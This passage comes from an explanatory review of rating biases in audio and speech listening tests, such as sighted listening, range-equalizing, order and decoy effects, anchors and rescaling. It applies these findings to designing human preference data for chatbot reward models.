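What raters know about a system can also sway their judgments. MUSHRA and BS.1116 tests are double-blind, so neither the rater nor the person running the session knows which version is which.

Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, measured how much seeing and identifying loudspeakers affects listeners' ratings. Forty employees of Harman, an audio company, rated four loudspeakers playing four pieces of music. The researchers matched the loudspeakers' volume to within half a decibel. Twenty-five employees listened with the loudspeakers behind a cloth screen, while the other 15 could see them and knew each one's brand, model and price. Two of the loudspeakers were large, expensive Harman models, and a third was an expensive product from a competitor. The fourth was a small, cheap plastic Harman system, which the researchers included because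 it sounded much better than it looked.

The large Harman models got higher ratings when people could see them. The small system did slightly better than the competitor's product in the blind test but worse in the sighted one. Some listeners in the sighted test admitted that, before the music began, they had expected the small system to sound inferior.

Sighted listeners also responded less to real differences in sound, so a sighted test can miss these differences as well as produce false ones. When the researchers moved the loudspeakers to new positions in the room, the blind ratings changed considerably, but the sighted ratings barely changed.

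*The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests* (Olive, 2009) reports that some Harman staff had opposed blind testing because they believed their professional training made them immune to the biases of sighted tests. Experienced listeners were no more immune than inexperienced ones. This is also a reason to doubt that raters can ignore an answer's length just because they are asked to.

One weakness of the experiment is that all the listeners worked for the company that made three of the four loudspeakers. The sighted group also saw the brand, price and appearance together, so the results cannot show which of these mattered most. The loudspeakers were close in quality, and Toole and Olive accepted that the bias might be stronger or weaker if the differences were larger. In a second experiment, four experienced listeners took both tests and showed the same pattern, but they all took the blind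 test first.

Alan Sircom, then editor of the magazine *Hi-Fi+*, objected in a comment on Olive's article that people can see the loudspeakers they choose and use. Olive agreed that sighted tests are useful for measuring the influence of brand, price and design. A chatbot company could likewise show model names to predict which product customers will choose, but should hide them when it wants to know which answer is better.

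There seems to be no comparable experiment on chatbot names. The loudspeaker results make an effect plausible, especially when two answers are close in quality, but they cannot show how large it would be. Hiding the name may not be enough, because a regular user might recognise a model by the phrases it often uses or by its frequent emoji.

Speed can also influence raters. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French website, warns that a faster answer may seem more fluent or reliable regardless of its content. The site shows the answers together once both are ready, but the paper notes that differences in generation time may still affect how much attention users pay.

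## How surrounding items and presentation order change ratings

A clip's score depends on the other clips in the test and the order in which they play, even when raters cannot tell which system produced it. A context effect is a change in the same clip's rating caused by the other clips or their order.

### Four common biases

Range-equalizing bias is raters' tendency to spread their scores over the whole scale, whatever the true range of quality. If the true quality of three codecs is 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, raters who hear only those three might give them 10, 50 and 90. Some researchers call this the "rubber ruler" effect, because the scale seems to stretch to fit the material.

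Stimulus-spacing bias is the tendency to space scores evenly even when the differences in quality are uneven. If accurate scores for four codecs would be 20, 70, 75 and 80, a rater might instead give them 20, 40, 60 and 80. The order and range are correct, but the second codec's score is 30 points too low.

Contraction bias pulls scores towards the middle because raters avoid the ends of the scale. Clips that should score 10, 50 and 90 might get 25, 50 and 75.

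Raters with recency bias give extra weight to what they heard last. Suppose the first half of an excerpt deserves 80 and the second half 40. With equal weights, the excerpt would score 60. If the second half counts three times as much as the first, it scores 50, and with the halves reversed it would score 70.

These examples treat each clip as having a true score. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, questions whether sound quality has a true value, since it also depends on listeners' expectations, emotions and culture. Even without a true value, a laboratory wants the same clip to get the same score in two tests, and these biases can prevent that.

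### Large shifts in MUSHRA scores

Zielinski, Rumsey and Bech (2008) reviewed systematic errors in audio quality listening tests in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests* and found that these errors can reach 40% of the scale. That figure includes the effects of personal taste, mood, expectations and the look of the equipment, so it does not measure context effects alone. Zielinski's 2016 sequel focuses more narrowly on range-equalizing, spacing and contraction biases and uneven rating scales.

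Surrounding items can shift ratings even in MUSHRA, where every rater hears the original and two deliberately degraded anchors alongside the codecs. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) found shifts of up to 22% of the scale in two MUSHRA experiments. Zieliński later attributed the 22% shift to stimulus spacing, and shifts of up to 13% to range equalizing.

In a 2015 experiment, Zieliński took 20 seconds of jazz-rock and made 15 duller versions by filtering out more and more of the high frequencies. Some listeners rated a set of 11 versions that were mostly good, and others rated 11 that were mostly bad. Six versions, including the original and both anchors, appeared in both sets. The original and the worst version got similar scores in the two sets, but those in between did not. One of the anchors, the version with a cut-off at 7 kHz, scored up to 27 points higher among the bad versions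 than among the good ones.

Zieliński had suspected that the row of sliders contributed to the bias, since raters may dislike seeing several of them bunched together. Half of the 120 listeners therefore used a screen that showed one slider at a time, but the bias was no smaller. The listeners were all inexperienced, and two earlier studies with experienced listeners had found smaller maximum shifts of 22% and 17%. Zieliński tentatively suggests that experience reduces the bias, but he knew of no study that had compared the two groups directly.

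In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski had more than 120 inexperienced listeners use scales with and without labels. Stimulus spacing distorted the scale more than the labels did, so the mix of clips seems to matter more than the words on the scale.

Earlier clips can affect ratings even when clips are played one at a time, as in the ordinary MOS test, because raters remember them. A laboratory could avoid this by having each person rate only one clip, but it would then need a separate group of raters for every clip. Zieliński notes that such tests may also miss real differences and that some researchers suspect they are subject to contraction bias.

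### Re-rating 187 speech systems

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how removing the weaker systems from a test changes its MOS results. They started with an existing test in which 304 people had rated 187 sources of speech. Most were text-to-speech or voice-conversion systems from more than a decade of research, and a few were recordings of real people.

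The researchers sorted the 187 systems by score and ran four new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. They recruited 200 native English speakers, each of whom took part in only one test. Every listener heard about the same number of clips, because the researchers used more clips from each system as the number of systems fell. Listeners rated each clip from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Largest fall from original score |
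|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 1.28 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 of 187. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many clips a 1. An entry in the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, a speech-synthesis competition, fell the most, by 1.28 points, and now ranked last. The largest rise was only 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader.

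Listeners only partly stretched their ratings to fill the scale. They still chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of the speech's absolute quality.

The new tests also had new listeners, who may have been stricter than the original ones. But both tests used the same recruitment rules, and the entry that fell furthest lost 0.89 points in the test of 23 and 1.28 in the test of 11. Luck could also have contributed, because a system whose original score was high by chance was more likely to reach the top 11. Cooper and Yamagishi accept that this entry's original rank may have been unreliable. However, if individual scores vary by about a point, an average of 304 scores is uncertain by only about 0.1.

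A MOS depends on the test that produced it. Cooper and Yamagishi illustrate this with Tacotron 2, a Google speech system whose published scores fell over time. Its developers reported 4.53 in 2018, a 2020 study reported 4.20, and a 2022 study reported 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these scores are not directly comparable, because the listeners, sentences, training data and steps on the rating scale differed. But range-equalizing bias would produce this kind of decline as competing systems improved.

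They also describe a more controlled case, in which other researchers retested three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their ratings fell by a full point. A significant difference between two of them also disappeared, presumably because listeners now needed the upper part of the scale for the newer systems.

A narrow range of quality also reveals finer differences, as that lost difference suggests. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, the original test separated only two, while the two smallest new tests separated 25. Extra ratings cannot fully explain this, because the test of 93 systems separated 11 of the pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original test. The rank correlation between the 11 systems' order in the original test and in the smallest test was only 0.31 (1 would mean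 the same order), although the two pairs that the original test had separated kept their order.

A laboratory that wants to distinguish between systems of similar quality should therefore leave out much weaker ones. It should not then report that the lower-rated system is bad or that the gap is large, because testing only similar systems can make a small difference look big.

### How the previous item affects the next

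In the experiments above, the whole set of clips shifted the scores, but the item immediately before can also shift them. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) examined the ratings that online workers gave to Spanish–English translations. The workers judged batches of 100, and everyone with the same batch saw it in the same order.

Workers scored a translation lower after a bad translation than after a good one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations for a single worker's scores, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced it only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the same bad translation first. The effect was strongest in the first third of a batch and weakest in the last, which suggests that workers were still getting used to the scale at first. It was about six times as strong among workers rejected by the quality checks as among good workers.

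A bad neighbour lowered the score here, whereas range-equalizing bias would suggest that it should raise it. Workers probably start from their previous score and adjust too little. But the effect can also go the other way. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. That is only one person's impression, but it makes the direction of the effect hard to predict in a new task, and the effect hard to correct for afterwards.

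Earlier questions about the same item can also change ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a study in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first, and in 39.3% when asked about it after offensive language.

### Random and balanced orders

The simplest remedy, which Mathur and colleagues recommend, is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. If everyone gets the same shuffled list, every rater makes the same error. With separate orders, a given translation follows a bad one for some raters and a good one for others, so the errors tend to cancel out.

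They expected little harm to the overall ranking of translation systems in their data, because each system's translations appeared at random places in the batches, but the scores of individual translations were still biased. This bias is a more serious problem for preference data, because a reward model is trained on individual answers.

Random orders can also be uneven when there are few raters. If four raters each hear four systems in random order, the chance that each system comes first exactly once is only about 9%. A Latin square guarantees it. This is a grid in which every system appears once in each row and once in each column:

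| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

With eight or twelve raters, the experimenter uses each row two or three times. In this square, each system also comes immediately after every other system exactly once. A simpler square (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) lacks that property, because A immediately follows D in three of its four rows.

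Suppose D is so bad that whatever follows it gains 0.4 points. In the simpler square, A gains 0.3 on average and the other systems gain nothing, so A may beat an equally good B. In the balanced square, A, B and C each gain 0.1, so the comparison between them is fair. D gains nothing because it cannot follow itself, so its rating ends up 0.1 too low relative to the others.

Shuffling the presentation order or balancing it with a Latin square does not remove range-equalizing bias, because every rater still hears the same systems. In a test of four good systems, the worst may still score badly.

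### Do people favour the first answer?

Evidence is mixed on whether people comparing two chatbot answers are influenced by which one comes first or appears on the left. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who judged debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Position may matter more in debates than with two short answers that a rater can reread.

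*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller lean in the other direction. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. The second answer may have been fresher in raters' minds. The researchers also suspect that stronger models wrote more of the second answers, in which case the raters were right to prefer them.

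A developer can avoid this uncertainty by randomising the positions of the answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined human votes in which the positions were random, and people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. *PerSo* (2026), which tests language models on persuasion, also randomised the order, but the correct answer still came second in most of the examples its human raters saw. Their choices therefore could not show whether they favoured a position or recognised the correct answer.

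Position can affect ratings even when raters choose the first and second answers equally often. If half the raters always chose the first answer and half always chose the second, each position would still get 50% of the choices. A more direct check is to show the same pair in both orders, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with 15 pairs of answers per instruction. A rater who picks the first answer both times is choosing by position or has no real preference.

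Language models that act as judges often have a clearer preference for one position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested such judges on each pair in both orders. On average, they chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%. But the three models in *Automated Concept Discovery* favored the second answer, so a developer has to check each judge separately.

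Showing each answer first equally often stops position from favoring either one overall, but some votes still depend on position instead of quality. Suppose raters pick the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons, and prefer A in 80% of the rest. With balanced positions, A wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of the time, so a reward model trained on these votes will underestimate A's lead.

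### Adding a third answer

A third option can change the choice between the first two. Marketing researchers have studied this since at least 1982, when Joel Huber and colleagues tested what *Instructed to Bias* (2023) calls the decoy effect. They asked people to choose between two products that differed in, say, price and quality. They then added a decoy that was worse in every respect than one of the products, but not than the other. The decoy tends to make the product that clearly beats it more popular, even though nobody has a reason to buy the decoy itself.

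*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes two related effects. In the compromise effect, an option gains votes when a more extreme one makes it look moderate. For example, a 300-word answer may seem long beside a 100-word answer, but reasonable when a 900-word answer is also shown. In the similarity effect, a new option takes votes mainly from the option it resembles.

The vote-splitting that *RLHF and IIA* simulated is an example of the similarity effect. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options cannot represent this effect, because the extended formula assumes that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the existing options' choice probabilities.

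There is also some evidence of the effect with real chatbot answers. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges three answers at a time. Sometimes two of the answers came from closely related models, such as two versions of Llama, and sometimes all three came from unrelated models. A related answer took votes mostly from the other related answer, but the effect was small, enough to move an even split between that answer and the unrelated one to about 52.5% for the unrelated one. When the researchers compared votes on the same prompt, the effect was clear for only two of the judges.

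For human ratings, they used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated up to four answers on one screen. The effect was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, where it was large enough to turn an even split into about 60–40. Across all version pairs, the result was consistent with no effect.

Raters in PRISM may also have stretched their scores across the scale. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a typical gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest ratings on one screen, on a scale from 1 to 100, which is wide for three or four answers to the same prompt. However, the answers came from 21 models and may have differed that much in quality. To find out, researchers would have to show the same answer alongside better and worse ones, as Zieliński did with his filtered music.

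### What a forced choice removes

Range-equalizing, spacing and contraction biases change the scores raters give but usually not the order of the items. If two codecs that should score 70 and 80 get 50 and 90 instead, the second still ranks higher. A forced choice between two items records only their order, so it removes most of the effect of these three biases.

A forced choice also has the advantage of a narrow range. Cooper and Yamagishi describe pairwise comparison as an extreme case of narrowing the test. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness rating. Some of this agreement must be chance, because three raters picking at random will all choose the same answer a quarter of the time. But the result suggests that people can see differences that a five-point scale does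 not capture.

Position and recency still have an effect, because one answer has to come first. Earlier items also still affect choices. In one forced-choice task that Mathur and colleagues examined, workers chose which of two events happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if they had given it on the previous item, after controlling for the correct answer. They may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black. A rater who has picked the left-hand answer five times in a row might start to look for a reason to pick the right-hand one.

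Range-equalizing bias probably returns when raters must also say how much better the chosen answer is. A rater who sees only close pairs may say "much better" for differences they would have called "slightly better" in a more varied batch.

How similar two answers are also affects the votes. In Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern across 1.8 million votes, and it was strongest between versions of one model. When the Bradley–Terry formula predicted that one version would beat another 70% of the time, the votes implied about 76%. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so raters judge them on the few details that differ. Different tastes among voters could produce the same pattern, and the votes alone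 are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. In either case, one score per model cannot predict every matchup, even if raters only choose between answers.

### Pooling ratings from successive models

Developers often collect data in rounds, each with answers from a better model than the last. This makes it risky to combine ratings from different rounds. Suppose that January's answers deserve 20, 40 and 60 out of 100, and June's deserve 60, 70 and 80. If raters use the whole five-point scale each time, both sets get 1, 3 and 5:

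| Round | Quality out of 100 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20, 40, 60 | 1, 3, 5 |
| June | 60, 70, 80 | 1, 3, 5 |

An answer worth 60 gets a 5 in January and a 1 in June. In the pooled data, January's answer worth 40 also has a higher rating than June's answer worth 60. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to reward the older model's faults. Real raters do not stretch the scale this far, but a one-point shift, like that seen with the old Blizzard systems, is enough to reverse many comparisons.

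Correcting each rater's scores by their session average, as ITU's formula does, would not help, because it would give January and June the same average and remove any improvement the raters had noticed.

Ratings can also drift when the material stays similar. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One annotator labelled two batches on different days and, for papers from the same year, marked 5.6% of uses as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The share was steady within each batch. Because the items came in random order, this drift affected comparisons between kinds of paper less.

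Choices are safer to pool than ratings, because a preference for one June answer over another does not depend on how January's raters used the scale. But if both answers in every pair come from the same round, raters never compare answers from different rounds. Since the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on gaps between rewards, the reward model has to infer the difference between rounds from similarities in the text.

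The developer can avoid this by including some January answers in the June round and shuffling them among the new ones. Repeating a few fixed answers in every round, as audio engineers do with anchors, also shows how far the scale has moved. The best way to find out whether a new version is better than the old one is to compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models had an error of about 2.5 points that did not shrink with more votes.

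## Hidden references, anchors and identical pairs

Shuffling spreads context effects more evenly among systems, but it doesn't show how large those effects are or whether raters can hear the faults. To find out, experimenters add material whose quality they already know. This can be an unmarked copy of the original (a hidden reference), a deliberately damaged copy (an anchor) or a pair of identical samples.

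### Can raters find the original?

In a BS.1116 test, a rater who gives the unmarked original 5.0 and the codec 4.2 has probably heard the codec's fault. If the scores are reversed, the rater has heard a fault that is not there. One trial is weak evidence, because someone who hears no difference will still guess right half the time. But they will be right in 12 or more of 16 trials only about 4% of the time.

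ITU argues that the difference between the grades for originals and processed clips shows that raters were judging the damage. Some researchers therefore report only the difference. Pinson and Wolf did this for a video test in *An objective method for combining multiple subjective data sets*. If a viewer gives an unmarked original 80 out of 100 and the compressed version 65, the compressed version scores 85, which is 100 minus the 15-point difference. A viewer who dislikes the clip and gives 50 and 35 produces the same score. A version rated higher than the original scores above 100.

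The faults in a MUSHRA test are usually obvious, so the ITU says laboratories do not need a hidden reference to check that raters can hear the faults. Raters have more difficulty deciding whether, say, a muffled voice is worse than a crackling one. The hidden reference still shows whether raters use the top of the scale as intended, and laboratories exclude raters who often mark the reference down.

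### What anchors do

Both standard MUSHRA anchors are low-pass copies of the original, made by filtering out its high frequencies. The low anchor keeps frequencies up to 3.5 kHz and sounds about as muffled as an old telephone call. The mid anchor keeps frequencies up to 7 kHz, the bandwidth of the lines broadcasters use for commentary. If a codec scores below the mid anchor, listeners rated it worse than a familiar kind of broadcast sound.

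Anchors also make it harder for raters to stretch the scale, because a much worse version already gets the lowest scores. The effect is only partial, since the large shifts in the 2007 MUSHRA experiments occurred with both anchors present.

The choice of anchor can change the outcome too. BS.1534 acknowledges that "anchors can affect the test results" and recommends anchors whose faults resemble those of the systems under test. It also lists six requirements for a good anchor, several of which compare it with the standard low-pass ones:

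1. The order of the systems should stay much the same as with the standard anchors.
2. Raters should use more of the scale for the systems under test.
3. The anchor should sound more like those systems, even if raters then take longer to judge it.
4. Raters should be able to make fine distinctions between mid-range systems.
5. The low and mid anchors should score about 20–30 points apart.
6. The damage should depend little on the material.

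The low-pass filter does badly on the last requirement. *Sines, Transient, Noise Neural Modeling of Piano Notes* (2024) describes a MUSHRA test of synthesised piano notes from the middle of the keyboard. These notes contain little high-frequency sound, so the researchers lowered the cut-off to 1 kHz to make the damage noticeable.

An anchor can also have the wrong kind of distortion. In a pilot for *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025), listeners found it harder to judge speech codecs beside a low-pass anchor, because muffling is unlike the distortion that codecs produce. The researchers replaced that anchor with speech coded by Opus, a widely used codec, at a very low 6 kilobits per second.

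Even two versions of this anchor gave different results. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, tested a variant of MUSHRA in which listeners rate one codec at a time beside a fixed reference and anchor. The codec Stablecodec scored below the codec ESC when the anchor was Opus at 6 kilobits per second, and did so again when the test was repeated. It scored higher than ESC when the anchor was Opus at 9 kilobits per second. The better anchor also lowered the codecs' scores and spread some of them further apart. In standard MUSHRA tests, where listeners could compare the two codecs directly, Stablecodec did not score below ESC with either anchor.

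Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortions of the 6-kilobit anchor caused the reversal. But Stablecodec also scored below ESC in an ordinary ACR test, which had no anchor beside each clip, so the cause remains unclear.

### The telephone reference unit

Telephone engineers have their own anchor, which they can set to any level of damage. The modulated noise reference unit (MNRU), defined in ITU-T P.810, adds noise that rises and falls with the speech:

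y = x × (1 + 10^(−Q/20) × n)

Here x is the speech signal at one instant, n is random noise with a typical size of 1, and y is the result. Q sets the amount of damage, in decibels. The noise is typically about 40% as large as the speech at a Q of 8, 10% at 20, and 1% at 40. The noise is multiplied by the speech, so silence stays silent.

A laboratory can include speech at several Q values and find the one that gets the same MOS as a new codec. As in the iso-preference test, the result is a level in decibels that other laboratories can reproduce. The unit began as analogue hardware, and digital versions followed. The latest revision, ITU (2023), extended the digital version to speech with the full range of audible frequencies. The noise in this version is weaker at high frequencies, as speech is.

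The comparison becomes less useful when a system's faults sound nothing like this noise. The standard test for noisy speech, P.835, recommends 12 reference conditions, with Q from 8 to 40. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020) replaced the MNRU with another kind of distortion because noise-removal software damages speech very differently. The software MNRU had also received higher scores than the standard reported, so the same nominal damage does not guarantee the same score.

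### False preferences between identical sounds

People often report a difference between two identical sounds. The Audio Engineering Society (AES) paper *Can You Trust Your Ears?* (Nousaine, 1991) reviewed 15 years of published blind listening tests and found this tendency in every test that provided enough data to check.

*Wishful Thinking*, an article Nousaine wrote for a Boston audio club, gives figures for three of these tests. In 1978, the amplifier maker Quad asked listeners whether they preferred A, B or neither. When both were the same amplifier, listeners expressed a preference 35% of the time. In a 1986 test by the reviewer Martin Colloms, listeners reported a difference in 35% of identical pairs. The magazine *Stereophile* tested supposed improvements to CD sound, such as green ink on the disc, and its listeners reported a difference in 58% of identical pairs.

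These figures do not mean that the listeners heard nothing real. They provide a baseline for the pairs that did differ:

| Test | "Different" when identical | "Different" when different |
|---|---|---|
| Colloms, amplifiers | 14 of 40 (35%) | 95 of 150 (63%) |
| *Stereophile*, one part of the CD test | 132 of 194 (68%) | 132 of 186 (71%) |

The CD listeners reported differences almost equally often for different and identical pairs, so there is no sign that they could tell the discs apart. The amplifier listeners reported a difference for 63% of the different pairs and 35% of the identical ones. Nousaine concluded that they had shown no ability to distinguish the amplifiers, because they were right about 63% of the different pairs and 65% of the identical ones. But listeners who could hear no difference would say "different" equally often for both kinds of pair, so the rates to compare are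 63% and 35%.

Olivier Van Cantfort, a reader whose letter appears with the article, calculated that chance alone would produce such a low count for the identical pairs only about 0.12% of the time. Caution is still warranted because Colloms left out about a quarter of the trials.

An experimenter should also balance the identical pairs. In an amplifier test, *Stereophile* used four identical and four different pairs, with each amplifier appearing equally often in each position. It rotated the music in case some pieces made people more likely to guess "different". *Stereophile* later complained that Nousaine had wrongly told an AES conference that this test found no significant difference.

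### Linking two batches

Shared clips can also help put scores from different tests on one scale. For example, a laboratory might rate codecs in two batches and include the same three clips in both. The table shows the three clips' scores in the first batch and two possible results for the second.

| Shared clip | Batch 1 | Batch 2, shifted | Batch 2, shifted and stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
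| Middling | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Good | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

In the shifted version, every shared clip scores 0.3 points higher in batch 2. If a new codec scores 4.2 in that batch, the laboratory can subtract 0.3 and report 3.9. A straight-line fit, which estimates a multiplier as well as a shift, gives the same answer because the multiplier is 1.

In the stretched version, the shared clips still score 0.3 higher on average, so subtraction again gives 3.9. But it also turns the good clip's 4.6 into 4.3, when batch 1 gave it 4.0. The straight line that matches all three clips is

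batch 1 score = 0.77 × batch 2 score + 0.46

and it puts the new codec at about 3.7.

A straight-line fit can do worse than subtraction when the shared clips have scores that are too close together. Suppose there are only two, with scores of 3.0 and 3.2 in batch 1. A shift of 0.3 should give 3.3 and 3.5 in batch 2, but by chance they score 3.25 and 3.55. Subtraction still gives the new codec 3.9. The fitted line has a multiplier of 0.67 and gives it 3.6, because the two errors of 0.05 affect the fit in the same way as a change in how raters use the scale.

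Both methods fail if raters treat the shared clips differently from the new systems. For example, if the shared clips are muffled and the new codec sounds robotic, raters may become harsher about robotic voices without changing their scores for the shared clips, so the laboratory won't see a shift to correct.

Shifts and stretches both occur in real tests. Pinson and Wolf describe four laboratories that ran the same video test from identical tapes. Viewers in one laboratory used more of the scale than those in another, and some laboratories' scores were shifted relative to others'. The test covered lower-quality video and shared 20 clips with a companion test of higher-quality video. A straight-line fit between the two tests gave a multiplier of 0.919, with a margin of error of 0.25. A 50-point difference in the higher-quality test could correspond to a difference of about 33 to 58 points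 in the lower-quality one, even though each test had at least 67 viewers.

A larger overlap gave better results. Pinson and Wolf took 185 clips from six experiments and had 20 new viewers rate them all. They then fitted a straight line for each experiment, relating its old scores to the new ones. In only 0.08% of comparisons between two clips, one clip was clearly better in the old scores and the other was clearly better in the new scores. More often, one set of scores showed a clear difference and the other did not. This test favours the method, because the researchers fitted the lines to the same clips they used to check the agreement.

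### Should laboratories rescale scores?

The two fields give conflicting advice about reference conditions. *AlignNet* (Pieper and Voran, 2024) reports that many telephone experiments used to include the MNRU specifically so that researchers could align their scores. This is no longer common, probably because modern faults sound so different from the MNRU's noise. Reference conditions also take up listening time that a laboratory could use to test new systems.

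BS.1534 says that additional anchors show how systems compare with familiar levels of quality and "should not be used for rescaling results between different tests". Lechler and colleagues do rescale between tests. They recommend that online listeners compare at most six versions at once, so a large set of codecs needs several tests. They set the reference to 100 in every test and the anchor to its average across the tests, then rescale the other scores linearly. Suppose that in one test the anchor gets 20, the reference 90 and a codec 55, halfway between them. If the anchor's average across the tests is 25, the anchor moves to 25, the reference to 100 and the codec to 62.5, which is still halfway.

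Lechler and Balić rescaled their one-at-a-time scores in a similar way and compared them with standard MUSHRA. In two experiments, the largest differences were 3.4 and 0.5 points out of 100, which supports the method. However, the reversed ranking of Stablecodec and ESC shows that rescaling cannot always correct the order.

Zieliński's results for filtered music show a more serious weakness of rescaling. The scores moved in the middle of the range but hardly at the ends, so a laboratory that rescaled by the two ends would have found almost nothing to correct and left the large error in the middle. ITU's rule therefore seems right when the tests contain different mixes of quality. Rescaling is safer when the mixes are similar and the shared clips cover the whole range.

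Telephone engineers can often avoid the problem. Raake et al. describe in *Speech Quality of Wideband Codecs* how engineers testing a new speech codec for standardisation include an established codec and set thresholds for the new one to pass. The decision then depends on the difference between codecs within one test.

Pieper and Voran propose a method for training speech-quality models on several datasets that need not share any clips. One part of the model estimates a clip's quality, and a much smaller part converts the estimate to each dataset's scale. On nine small datasets, the full method raised the correlation with listeners' scores from 0.77 to 0.87. Most of that gain came from training on one dataset before adding the others, a step that raised the correlation to 0.84 without the conversion.

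### Versions for written answers

Designing the controls for such tests is harder than finding software to run them. Morrison, Tang and colleagues (2022) have already released ReSEval, a free tool that runs MUSHRA and pairwise tests on text and images as well as sound.

A developer could start by putting the same 20 pairs of answers in every batch. If 70% of 200 votes favour the first model's answers in January and 55% do in June, the change is too large to be chance, so the raters or their standards have probably changed. If the same people return, they may remember their earlier choices, so the developer should draw the pairs from a larger pool.

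Some raters must also compare the fixed answers with new ones, because repeating the old pairs does not link the two rounds.

In text, an anchor is a good answer with a known fault. If the question is how long it takes to drive 150 km at 60 km/h, the correct answer is 2 hours 30 minutes, and the damaged copy gives 2 hours 50 minutes. To create an anchor with a missing step, the developer could remove the line about turning off the power from instructions for replacing a light switch. A harmless sentence of the same length should replace it, or raters may reject the damaged copy just because it is shorter.

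The developer can make one copy of an answer with a subtle fault and another with several obvious ones, like the mid and low anchors. If raters prefer the intact answer to the subtle copy 75% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of about 1.1. If a new model also beats the old one 75% of the time, its improvement is roughly equal to the difference between the intact answer and the subtle copy. This comparison is less exact than the MNRU because errors vary in importance. A wrong dose in medical advice could kill someone, whereas a wrong date in a recipe's history may hardly matter.

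Partial precedents already exist. The lawyers in JudgmentBench compared answers written to different levels of quality, although the researchers could not be sure that each answer matched its intended level. The mismatched prompts in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also work as a crude low anchor, since the answers are plainly irrelevant.

Identical pairs need more adaptation, because readers can see that two paragraphs match word for word, so an exact copy mainly tests attention. Two careful rewordings of one answer would be a better test of false preferences, provided experts agree that neither is better. Raters also need a tie option, because in a forced choice identical pairs can reveal only a bias towards one position.

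Among the painting experts studied by Zhao and colleagues, the painting labelled A won between 52.8% and 70.0% of comparisons, depending on the expert, and the share of ties ranged from none to 25.7%. Identical pairs would have helped to show how much of this came from habit. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image preferences, looked for such habits in the ordinary answers and discarded responses from people who almost always picked the same side. This method catches extreme cases but would miss a slight tendency to favour one side.

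*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 votes on pairs of AI-built websites, then dropped all ties and all pairs whose text differed by less than 5%. This filtering leaves clearer examples for testing an AI judge, but it removes the votes needed to estimate how often people prefer one of two nearly identical sites.

There seems to be no preference dataset from 2025 or 2026 that combines repeated comparisons, deliberately damaged answers and identical pairs.

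### Answers without a perfect reference

A letter of condolence, unlike a codec's output, has no original to match, so a test of such letters can't include a hidden reference in the strict sense. It can still use the other controls. Raters can compare two equivalent letters without an ideal letter, and an intact answer only has to be better than a damaged copy of itself.

When a question has a known answer, developers can show it to raters. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw the correct answer beside two anonymous responses and could choose either response, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". The displayed answer resembles the labelled original in BS.1116. Developers could also include an unmarked correct answer among the responses to test whether raters recognise it.

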